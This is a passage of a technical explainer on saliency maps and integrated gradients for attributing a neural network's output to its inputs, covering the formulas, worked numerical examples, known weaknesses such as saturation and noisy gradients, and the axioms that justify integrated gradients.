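# Saliency maps and integrated gradients: how they attribute a neural network's output to its input, and why they do not explain high-level concepts

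## Attributions, gradients and concepts

Saliency maps and integrated gradients are methods for tracing a neural network's output back to its input. Both work on a trained network without changing it. They give each part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, a number for its share in one output. When the numbers are laid over a photograph as colours, people readily take the resulting picture as an explanation of the output. Whether it is one depends on which of at least three things the viewer wants to know.

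### From pixels to a score

Suppose an image classifier receives a photograph of a zebra and outputs the label "zebra". The network receives the photograph as a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528. The first layer multiplies these by weights (numbers fixed by training), adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative sums to zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process. The last layer outputs one score per class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network with 1,000 classes that they had trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. For attribution, the network is a function that takes 150,528 numbers and returns 1,000.

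Each number a neural network takes as input is an *input feature*. In a language model, each word or piece of a word enters as a long list of numbers called its embedding, and each number in that list is a separate input feature. To get one attribution score per word, people usually add up the scores for the numbers in its embedding.

An attribution concerns a single output number, the *target score*, which here is the zebra score for this photograph. This can be the raw score or a probability. Classifiers usually compute probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each raw score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Suppose a network has only two classes, with a zebra score of 4 and a horse score of 2. The probability of "zebra" is then 0.88. If the horse score drops to 0 and the zebra score stays the same, the probability rises to 0.98. A pixel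 can therefore affect the probability purely through its effect on another class. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score to exclude the effect of other classes, while other work on attribution uses the probability. Two maps of the same photograph may differ only because of this choice.

### The gradient and what it costs

The *gradient* lists, for each input feature, the rate at which the target score changes as that feature changes by a very small amount. If the entry for a pixel value is 0.03, raising that value by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.003, provided the score is close to linear over that range.

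If a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every picture. A deep network's gradient changes from picture to picture, but near a particular photograph x₀, a weighted sum approximates the score: S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel value i at x₀.

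Backpropagation, the procedure engineers use to train networks, computes the entire gradient without approximation steps. However many inputs there are, it takes only a constant factor more computation than one run of the function. A simpler method is to raise each pixel value slightly in turn, rerun the network and note the difference. For the zebra, this takes 150,529 runs, including one on the original picture. It is also inexact, because very small steps suffer from rounding error and larger ones give poor approximations. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yu. E. Nesterov's work, contrasts this trade-off with the much better method of backpropagation.

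The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a small example, the function ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. A forward pass computes and stores the logarithm (0.693), the product (10), the sine (−0.959) and the total (11.652). The backward pass starts at the total and computes how much it changes per unit change in each part, which is 1 for the logarithm, 1 for the product and −1 for the sine. It then works back to the inputs. The input x₁ feeds the logarithm, with slope 0.5, and the product, with slope 5, so its gradient is 5.5. The input x₂ feeds the product, with slope 2, and the sine, with slope 0.284. Because the sine is subtracted, the gradient for x₂ is 2 − 0.284 = 1.716. One backward pass produces both gradients, and one would still be enough with 150,528 inputs.

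Published estimates of how much computation the sweep takes differ somewhat. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* puts it at typically two to three times the computation of the function itself, and always less than six times; *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives "often about 4 to 5". These figures are for programs in general. For neural networks, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, counted the arithmetic layer by layer. In training, the backward pass through a typical deep network takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because most layers need two multiplications of the forward size, one to carry the sensitivities back to the previous layer and one to compute the gradient for the weights. A saliency map doesn't need the weight gradients, so its backward pass takes only about as much arithmetic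 as one forward pass. The method also needs memory, because the intermediate values from the forward pass must be stored until the backward pass has used them.

### Attributions, baselines and concepts

An *attribution* is a list of numbers, one for each input feature's contribution to the target score. A *saliency map* is an attribution drawn as a picture over the input. Without qualification, the term means the map made from the plain gradient.

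"Part in the target score" has no precise definition that everyone must accept. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that there are as many unknowns as features but only one prediction to fit them to. Infinitely many lists of 150,528 numbers add up to the same zebra score. Researchers narrow the choice by requiring properties that a good list should have, for example that a feature gets zero if the score does not depend on it. Wang and colleagues add that such properties may be desirable without guaranteeing a useful explanation.

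One way to make the phrase more definite is to compare the photograph with a reference input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, defines an attribution relative to a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of whatever is in the picture. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan reason that when people hold a cause responsible for an outcome, they have in mind how things would have gone without it. Integrated gradients need a baseline for this comparison, unlike the plain gradient. The paper uses a black image for photographs and an embedding of zeros for text, but other choices are possible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the average of the data, a random sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the picture among the references in use.

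A *concept* is a property that people name and that no single input feature carries, such as "striped". A pixel on a zebra's flank may be dark because of a stripe or a shadow, and in the next photograph the same position may show grass. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which made the zebra and its stripes a standard example, describes the mismatch between features and concepts geometrically. The network's state is a point in a space whose axes are pixel values or neuron activities, but people think in a space whose axes are concepts such as "striped" or "curly", so an interpretation has to translate from one space to the other. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) treats concepts such as the objects, lighting and background in a photographed scene as causes of the pixels, and the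 pixels as causes of the score.

### Three questions about the zebra

The gradient measures how much the zebra score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large entry in the gradient as marking a pixel that needs only a small change to move the score a lot. A bright patch on the zebra's flank in the saliency map therefore means that the score is sensitive to those pixels, at their current values and for small changes.

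The person may instead want to know how much each pixel value contributed to the score. Suppose the zebra score is 12 for the photograph and 1 for a black image. The 11-point difference is divided among the pixel values, and some shares may be negative. A method satisfies *completeness* if the shares add up to the difference. Integrated gradients has this property. It averages the score's gradient for each pixel value along the straight line from the black image to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the change in the pixel value.

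The gradient for a feature can differ considerably from the feature's share of the total change in output, even when there is only one feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a tiny network whose output equals its input from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero because a small change in the input doesn't change the output. But the output has risen from 0 at a baseline input of 0 to 1, and the whole difference is attributed to this feature because there are no others.

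Most people, though, would ask whether the network would still output "zebra" if the animal had no stripes. This is a *counterfactual question*, which asks what the model would output if something about the input were different. The other two questions can also take a counterfactual form, with a slightly brighter pixel or a black image as the alternative. Here the alternative is a photograph of an animal without stripes. The answer is the *concept effect*, the change in the target score when the concept changes and everything not caused by it stays fixed. If the stripeless animal gets a zebra score of 5 where the original got 12, the effect of removing the stripes is −7.

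A formal version for a single input appears in *CEBaB* (2022), a work on the effects of concepts in language models. It starts from the circumstances that produced the actual input, which it writes as u. For the photograph these would be the same animal in the same pose, in the same light, in front of the same camera. Then it sets the concept to its new value, lets the process that generates inputs run again under those circumstances, takes the expected score of what comes out, and subtracts the score of the original:

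E[ S(X) | do(stripes = absent), U = u ] − S(x)

The "do" is standard notation for an intervention, which here means changing the stripes rather than selecting images without them. Photographs of stripeless animals would mostly show horses and cattle in fields, and a difference in score might come from the fields. The effect of the stripes also includes the consequences of changing them. For example, if the camera adjusts its exposure to the animal's coat, a plain coat may alter the brightness of the entire picture. Goyal and colleagues define the average effect over many images, which describes the classifier's general behavior rather than its response to one zebra.

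Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effect, and classify all gradient methods as showing only association unless further assumptions hold. That seems a little too strict for pixels. As Goyal and colleagues observe, the pixels of a given image determine the output, and to intervene on a pixel one only has to change it and run the network. Intervening on a concept, such as an animal's stripes, is harder because someone has to produce the photograph without it. They can retouch the original or use an image-generating model, but either way they have to decide what colour the coat should be.

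### Origins and present use

Researchers used gradients to explain individual decisions before large image networks existed. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a classification as the local gradient of the class probability, and tried it on flower measurements, handwritten digits and the toxicity of chemical compounds. They objected that existing methods mostly ranked features for a whole data set, which could hide what mattered in a particular case. Simonyan and colleagues, who credit them, applied the technique to deep image networks in 2013 and noted that a map for one class takes a single backward pass. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues added the baseline and the path from it to the input, using mathematics that economists developed in the 1970s to divide the cost of a joint project. They applied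 the method to photographs, retinal scans, text and molecules.

Medicine is now one of the main fields that use these methods. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes integrated gradients as widely used and especially valuable in medical imaging. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) combines saliency maps with language models for medical images, and *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) examines attribution for models that process X-rays together with text. In genetics, *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) draws on earlier work on integrated gradients, including a 2025 version for patients' health records. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses gradients to attribute a large language model's outputs to pieces of its input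 text. Researchers are also still modifying integrated gradients. *FRInGe* (2026) is a new variant, and it cites proposals for other baselines and paths.

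## Computing and reading a gradient saliency map

### From the gradient to a picture

To make a saliency map of the zebra photograph, a person first chooses the target score, usually the raw score of the highest-scoring class. Backpropagation then gives the gradient, with three entries per pixel. To get one number per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry and kept the largest of the three colour values:

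M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S/∂x(i, j, c)|

Here i and j give the pixel's position and c is the colour channel. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue, the map's value there is 0.05. The last step is to draw M as an image, with larger values brighter. Computing the gradient requires access to the network's weights, so someone who can only send inputs and read outputs can't make the map.

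Simonyan and colleagues justified the method with the first-order Taylor expansion, the weighted-sum approximation from the previous section. In a weighted sum, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters, so they read the gradient's entries the same way. This justification holds only for small changes to the input, and a theorem discussed later makes that limit precise.

The same gradient can produce quite different pictures depending on how it is displayed. Taking the absolute value hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that it gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggest that the sign depends on the surroundings, with negative gradients for a dark ball on a bright background and positive ones for a white ball on a dark background. For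 handwritten digits that are always white, the sign is informative and worth keeping. They also capped values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have far higher gradients than the rest and can leave the map almost entirely black.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by entering a 2013 contest in locating objects. They took the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background's. A standard segmentation program then used those colours to outline the object. With five guesses allowed per picture, their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained only on class labels, without object locations. But a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, which is why they needed the colour step. Finding the object also doesn't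 establish which of its properties produced the score.

### One number per word

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the method to text. They used the same expansion on word embeddings and took the absolute value of the gradient for each number in an embedding. Their embeddings had 60 numbers, so they drew each word as a row of 60 cells.

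Most people want one number per word. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives two ways to get it from a word's embedding e and its gradient g. One is the length of the gradient, √(Σ gᵢ²). The other multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding, sums the products and takes the absolute value, |Σ eᵢgᵢ|. The second score can be zero when the first is not. For an embedding of (2, −3) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.2), the length is about 0.36, but the products are 0.6 and −0.6, which sum to zero. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) uses products of gradient and input for every method it compares.

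Li and colleagues also found a sentence for which the map was misleading. They trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, to classify sentiment, and gave it "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The saliency map emphasised only the second clause, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When they ran "though the plot is interesting" by itself, the network confidently classified it as positive. The first clause must therefore have decided the result, even though its words had low saliency. Li and colleagues blame the first-order approximation, which may be too rough for a highly nonlinear score. Recurrent networks of this size are long out of date, but removing part of the input and running the model again is a check that works on any model.

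### Multiplying the gradient by the input

A common modification, used for both pictures and text, multiplies each gradient entry by the value of its input feature. In a weighted sum, the product wᵢxᵢ is the amount feature i adds to the score, so the products are a natural way to divide the total among the features, but this may not hold for other functions.

For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2). A small increase in x₁ raises the output by three times that amount, and a small increase in x₂ raises it by twice that amount. Gradient times input is (2 × 3, 3 × 2) = (6, 6), which sums to 12, double the output. Each 6 correctly measures how much the output would fall if that feature alone were set to zero. Because the output is a product, setting either feature to zero removes all of it, so the sum counts the output twice.

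The products of gradient and input do add up to the output if a network has only ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, and its layers add no constants (called biases). This is because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and the sum is correct for any function with that property. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a further result for these networks. ε-LRP and DeepLIFT (in its "rescale" form and with a baseline of zero), which pass the score back through the layers by their own rules, give the same attributions as gradient times input. Most networks in use have biases, so neither result holds for them in general.

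Smilkov and colleagues raise two objections to multiplying the gradient by the input. First, the sharper look of the resulting maps may come partly from the photograph itself, since an edge in the picture produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. Second, a feature whose value is zero always gets an attribution of zero. If black is encoded as 0, a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The choice of which value to encode as zero is also arbitrary. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average from their training images, so in their network the features with average values would get zero.

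### Saturation

The one-feature network from the previous section, whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level, computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so f(2) = 1. A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs, so the backward pass gives a gradient of 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives 2 × 0 = 0, even though the feature accounts for the whole output.

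Suppose a zebra score rises with the number of striped patches up to ten and then levels off, which researchers call *saturation*. In a photograph with thirty such patches, a small change to any one of them doesn't affect the score, so the map is dark over all the stripes, even though the score would be much lower without them. A dark area in a saliency map therefore doesn't show that the network ignores what is there. Integrated gradients, covered in the next section, address this problem.

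### Class score or probability

Simonyan and colleagues chose the raw class score to keep other classes out of the result. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a serious weakness in that choice. Let Sᵢ(x) be the score for class i, and add the same function g(x) to every class score:

S̃ᵢ(x) = Sᵢ(x) + g(x)

The common factor exp(g(x)) cancels in the softmax function, so scores of 14 for zebra and 12 for horse give the same zebra probability as the earlier scores of 4 and 2. Every probability stays the same for every input, but the gradient of each class score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. If g is 100 times the brightness of the top left pixel, the altered network classifies every photograph as before, but its saliency map will usually be brightest in the top left corner.

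The gradient of the probability is safe from this alteration. With two classes it is

∂P/∂x = P(1 − P)(∂S_zebra/∂x − ∂S_horse/∂x)

and g drops out of the difference. But the factor P(1 − P) brings back saturation. It is 0.105 when the zebra leads by 2 points and about 0.00005 when it leads by 10. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that when a network is very confident, random variation from training can easily dominate such small gradients. They also show that a tiny ripple in the loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability) can change its gradient a great deal. A sine wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 and the slope by up to 10. Using the difference between two raw scores as the target removes g without the shrinking factor, but the map then concerns why the network favours zebra over horse.

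These examples were constructed, and ordinary training need not produce anything like them. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the maps of ordinary networks look sensible. They hypothesise that a class score also roughly measures how probable the image is among images of that class, so its gradient reflects what such images look like. To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had an extra training term that brought this implicit measure closer to the real distribution of images, another had a term that pushed it further away, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked least important with the image's average colour and measured the accuracy. The maps from the first and third networks identified unimportant pixels best, and those from the second did worst.

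The comparison might only have shown that some networks tolerate damaged images better, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four networks' maps to choose pixels for the standard network. The maps from the first and third networks did better than the standard network's own. A good part of a map's quality apparently comes from the data, which is a problem for anyone who takes the map to explain one particular network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using class-score gradients for interpretation, but recommend that anyone who does use them compute them only on networks trained with one of the two helpful terms. Both terms lowered accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% with the first and to 76.6% with the gradient penalty, though they report that better settings exist for the first.

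### Why raw maps look noisy

A plain gradient map of a photograph usually shows scattered bright dots that are only roughly concentrated over the object. Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, so the dots aren't a computing error. Smilkov and colleagues allow that they may faithfully record how the network works, but think it more likely that the gradient varies sharply with tiny changes to the input. They followed one pixel's gradient while changing a photograph too slightly for people to see. The gradient changed considerably, even though the network classified every version correctly. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at edges, and the gradient jumps wherever the input crosses an edge.

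The way networks shrink an image between layers also leaves a pattern in the saliency map. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) demonstrates this with a 16 × 16 image and a single filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, which moves across the image two pixels at a time. The gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels in every block of four and −1 at the fourth, regardless of the image. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the fine-grained pattern in real maps to these shrinking steps, especially max-pooling. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so only that position receives a gradient on the backward pass. The pattern also appeared in an untrained network, and it changed clearly when the researchers replaced max-pooling with averaging.

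Muzellec and colleagues then tested whether the fine pattern carries information. They changed photographs slightly and predicted the new scores from the gradient, first intact and then with its fine detail filtered out. The filtered gradient predicted the scores almost as well as the original, and better than a shuffled gradient, random noise or a gradient of all zeros. Most of the dots are therefore not needed to predict the effect of small changes. Some may still be meaningful, because ReLU networks sometimes do rely on individual pixels, according to *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025).

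### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the dots away. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the photograph n times, computes a map M for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

They recommend noise with a standard deviation σ of 10–20% of the range from the lowest to the highest pixel value, and found little visible change beyond 50 copies. Using 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses nearly the same settings.

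A SmoothGrad map (before anyone takes absolute values) describes a blurred version of the network's score, because the average gradient over noisy copies of the input is the gradient of the average score over those copies. For example, the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a plain gradient of 0 at x = 2. With noise of standard deviation σ = 1, about 16% of the copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the averaged gradient is 0.16. With σ = 0.5 it is 0.02. The choice of σ determines how large a neighbourhood of the photograph the map describes, and the formula does not determine which size to use.

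The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. A pixel already at maximum brightness will exceed it in half the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these out-of-range values as a source of new noise and puts their share in SmoothGrad maps at up to 12.6%.

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, using 200 random images, because they knew of no accepted way to measure quality. Numerical comparisons have since become common. In one table in *Playing the network backward* (2026), SmoothGrad scores better than both the plain gradient and integrated gradients with a black baseline on all eight measures. Later sections discuss how far such measures can be trusted.

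### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation gives cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass itself. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU unit passes the signal arriving from the layer above if the unit's own input was positive on the forward pass, and otherwise passes zero. DeconvNet, an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus, ignores the forward input and passes the signal only if the signal is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions:

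| Input on the forward pass | Signal from the layer above | Ordinary gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that guided backpropagation does not compute a true gradient. For the score S = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) at a = 2 and b = 1, the gradient is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), as if b had no effect, although raising b lowers the score by the same amount. Its maps are sharp, but Smilkov and colleagues found that they often failed on images with a uniform background and distinguished poorly between two objects in one picture. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the guided backpropagation maps for the two classes are almost identical. Such a map can't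 explain why the network gave one class a higher score. The randomization tests described later examine whether guided backpropagation maps depend on the trained weights at all.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps that differ by class. Their method, Grad-CAM, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, the last one that still preserves positions in the image. This layer outputs a stack of coarse grids called channels, each recording how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the raw class score over all Z positions of channel Aᵏ, which gives the channel a weight:

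αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one channel has a weight of 0.5 and another has a weight of −0.3. At a position where their values are 4 and 2, the map's value is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Where their values are 0 and 2, the total is −0.6, so the map shows zero. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative totals because those positions probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps located objects less accurately.

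In the networks they used, the grid is 14 × 14, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. Grad-CAM scores positions in a hidden layer, so laying the map over the photograph assumes that each position stands for the pixels beneath it. This assumption works fairly well for locating objects. With one guess per picture, Grad-CAM's localization error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues on the same network. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the map and multiply it by the guided backpropagation map. For a tiger cat, the combined map highlights the stripes, but it also relies on guided backpropagation's altered backward rule. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM gets its smoothness by substituting a simpler model for the network, and they measure the resulting loss of faithfulness as an "explanation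 gap".

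## Computing integrated gradients

### The formula and why the shares add up

The plain gradient describes the score only at the photograph itself. Integrated gradients (IG) use the gradient at every point on the way from the baseline to the photograph. Let F be the function that gives the target score, x the input and x′ the baseline. The attribution for feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

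As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the points on this line are copies of the photograph at every brightness from black to full. The integral is the average, over these copies, of the output's gradient with respect to the feature, and the factor in front is the change in the feature from baseline to input. A feature with the same value in both therefore has an attribution of zero.

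Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write φ(α) for the score at point α on the line, so that φ(0) = F(x′) and φ(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the score changes along the line at the rate

φ′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives φ(1) − φ(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions. The attributions therefore sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

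The derivation needs the gradient to exist at almost every point on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere in the input space. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. The line can also run along a kink. For max(x₁, x₂), the inputs are tied at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so neither partial derivative exists there. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, provided that the gradient exists almost everywhere on the line itself. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the first condition. Where the second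 fails because of a tie, software typically follows a convention, such as treating one of the tied inputs as the larger. The attributions still add up to the correct total, but the split between the tied inputs is arbitrary.

The formula also handles saturation. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. Along the path from a baseline of 0 to this input, x = 2α, so the gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, which averages to 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole rise in the output. Similarly, a stripe that no longer affects a saturated zebra score can receive attribution from the darker copies of the photograph, where the score is still rising.

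### Summing over steps

A program replaces the integral with a sum. It divides the line into m equal steps, computes the gradient at the end of each step, averages the m gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

For the earlier function F = x₁x₂, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the gradient at the point (2α, 3α) is (3α, 2α). Its average along the line from baseline to input is (1.5, 1), so the exact attributions are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3. They add up to the output of 6, whereas gradient times input gave 12.

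With four steps, the gradients for x₁ are 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Their average is 1.875, which makes the attribution 3.75 instead of 3. The attribution for x₂ is also 3.75 instead of 3. The gradient grows along the line, so taking it at the end of each step makes the attributions too large. With m steps, they total 6(1 + 1/m) instead of 6.

| Steps m | Each attribution | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
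| 4 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 20 | 3.15 | 6.3 | 5% |
| 300 | 3.01 | 6.02 | 0.3% |
| Exact | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Nobody knows the exact attributions for a real network, but the computed ones should add up to F(x) − F(x′), which takes two extra forward passes to calculate. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this and increasing the number of steps m if the total is off. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, but a translation network needed 100 to 1,000 because its output was highly nonlinear. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so a map with 300 steps takes about 300 times as much computation as a plain saliency map.

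The check covers only the total, and errors in individual attributions can cancel. For F = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the exact attributions are (1, −1), but four steps give (1.25, −1.25). Both total 0, so the check passes although each attribution is 25% too large. A stricter test is to increase m and see whether the individual attributions change. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared attributions with their values at 300 steps and found 128 steps sufficient for AlexNet, an early image network. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) used 512 steps as the reference for a related method that attributes the output to routes through the network. On 1,012 images, the total was off by less than 1% even with the fewest steps tried, and at 64 steps the errors in individual contributions were also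 negligible. Other models need more steps. For one calculation on a language model with 128 reference inputs, *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of the inputs and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradients.

Placing the points better can save many steps. If the program takes the gradient in the middle of each step instead of at the end, the result for the product example is exact even with m = 1, because the gradient in that example grows linearly. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error for gradients taken at the start of each step, ½ Σ |g′(αₖ)| (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)², where g is the integrand. The bound is smallest when the points are closer together where the gradient changes quickly.

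*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network's ReLU units with polynomial ones, so that the gradient along the line is a polynomial of known degree. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical rule, integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly with m points. A network with three of the paper's polynomial blocks needs only four points. This method doesn't help explain an existing ReLU network.

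### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method mainly by argument because they distrusted the available tests. If scrambling the pixels with the highest attributions lowers the network's score, those pixels may have mattered, or the score may have dropped because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. If the attribution falls outside the object, as when their own map of a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf, the method may be at fault, or the network may really use the surroundings. They knew of no experiment that separated these cases, so they started from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should satisfy.

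*Sensitivity(a)* applies when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and have different scores. That feature must then get a non-zero attribution, since no other feature can account for the difference in scores. The plain gradient fails this requirement on the saturated network above. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation fail there too, because the signal passed back to the ReLU is −1 and both methods replace it with zero.

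*Sensitivity(b)*, also known as the dummy axiom, is the counterpart and requires that a feature get zero attribution if the function does not depend on it. Without this axiom, a map could attribute the output to features that the network does not use.

*Implementation invariance* means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. Networks often have more weights than they need, so training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function, and the attribution shouldn't depend on which ones it happened to reach. Gradients depend only on the function, so IG satisfies this axiom. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do not, and Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate it with two small networks:

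f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks always give the same output. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1, and the IG attributions are (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's rescale rule replaces each unit's slope with a ratio, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input between the baseline and the actual input. In f, the last ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and DeepLIFT also gives (1.5, −0.5). In g, the last ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and DeepLIFT gives (2, −1). Unlike slopes, these ratios generally don't obey the chain rule, so DeepLIFT's attributions can depend on how a network splits a function into stages, whereas IG's do not.

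*Linearity* requires that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. Averaging two models therefore also averages their attributions. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes attribution as a kind of forced linearization, which should at least preserve any linear structure the function already has. This linearization loses information. At (2, 3), the product x₁x₂ and the sum 1.5x₁ + x₂ both get the attributions (3, 3), even though in the product neither feature has any effect when the other is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features.

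*Symmetry* concerns two features whose values can be swapped without ever changing the output. It requires them to get equal attributions if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

Completeness is also an axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it especially desirable where people use the network's score as a number, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. They also describe it as a stronger form of sensitivity(a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this is true of IG, which gives zero to every unchanged feature, but not of attribution methods in general. A rule that always gives the whole difference in output to the first feature is complete, yet it gives nothing to the second feature when only the second has changed.

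### The uniqueness claims and their corrections

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. Any path γ(t) between them gives an attribution by the same reasoning:

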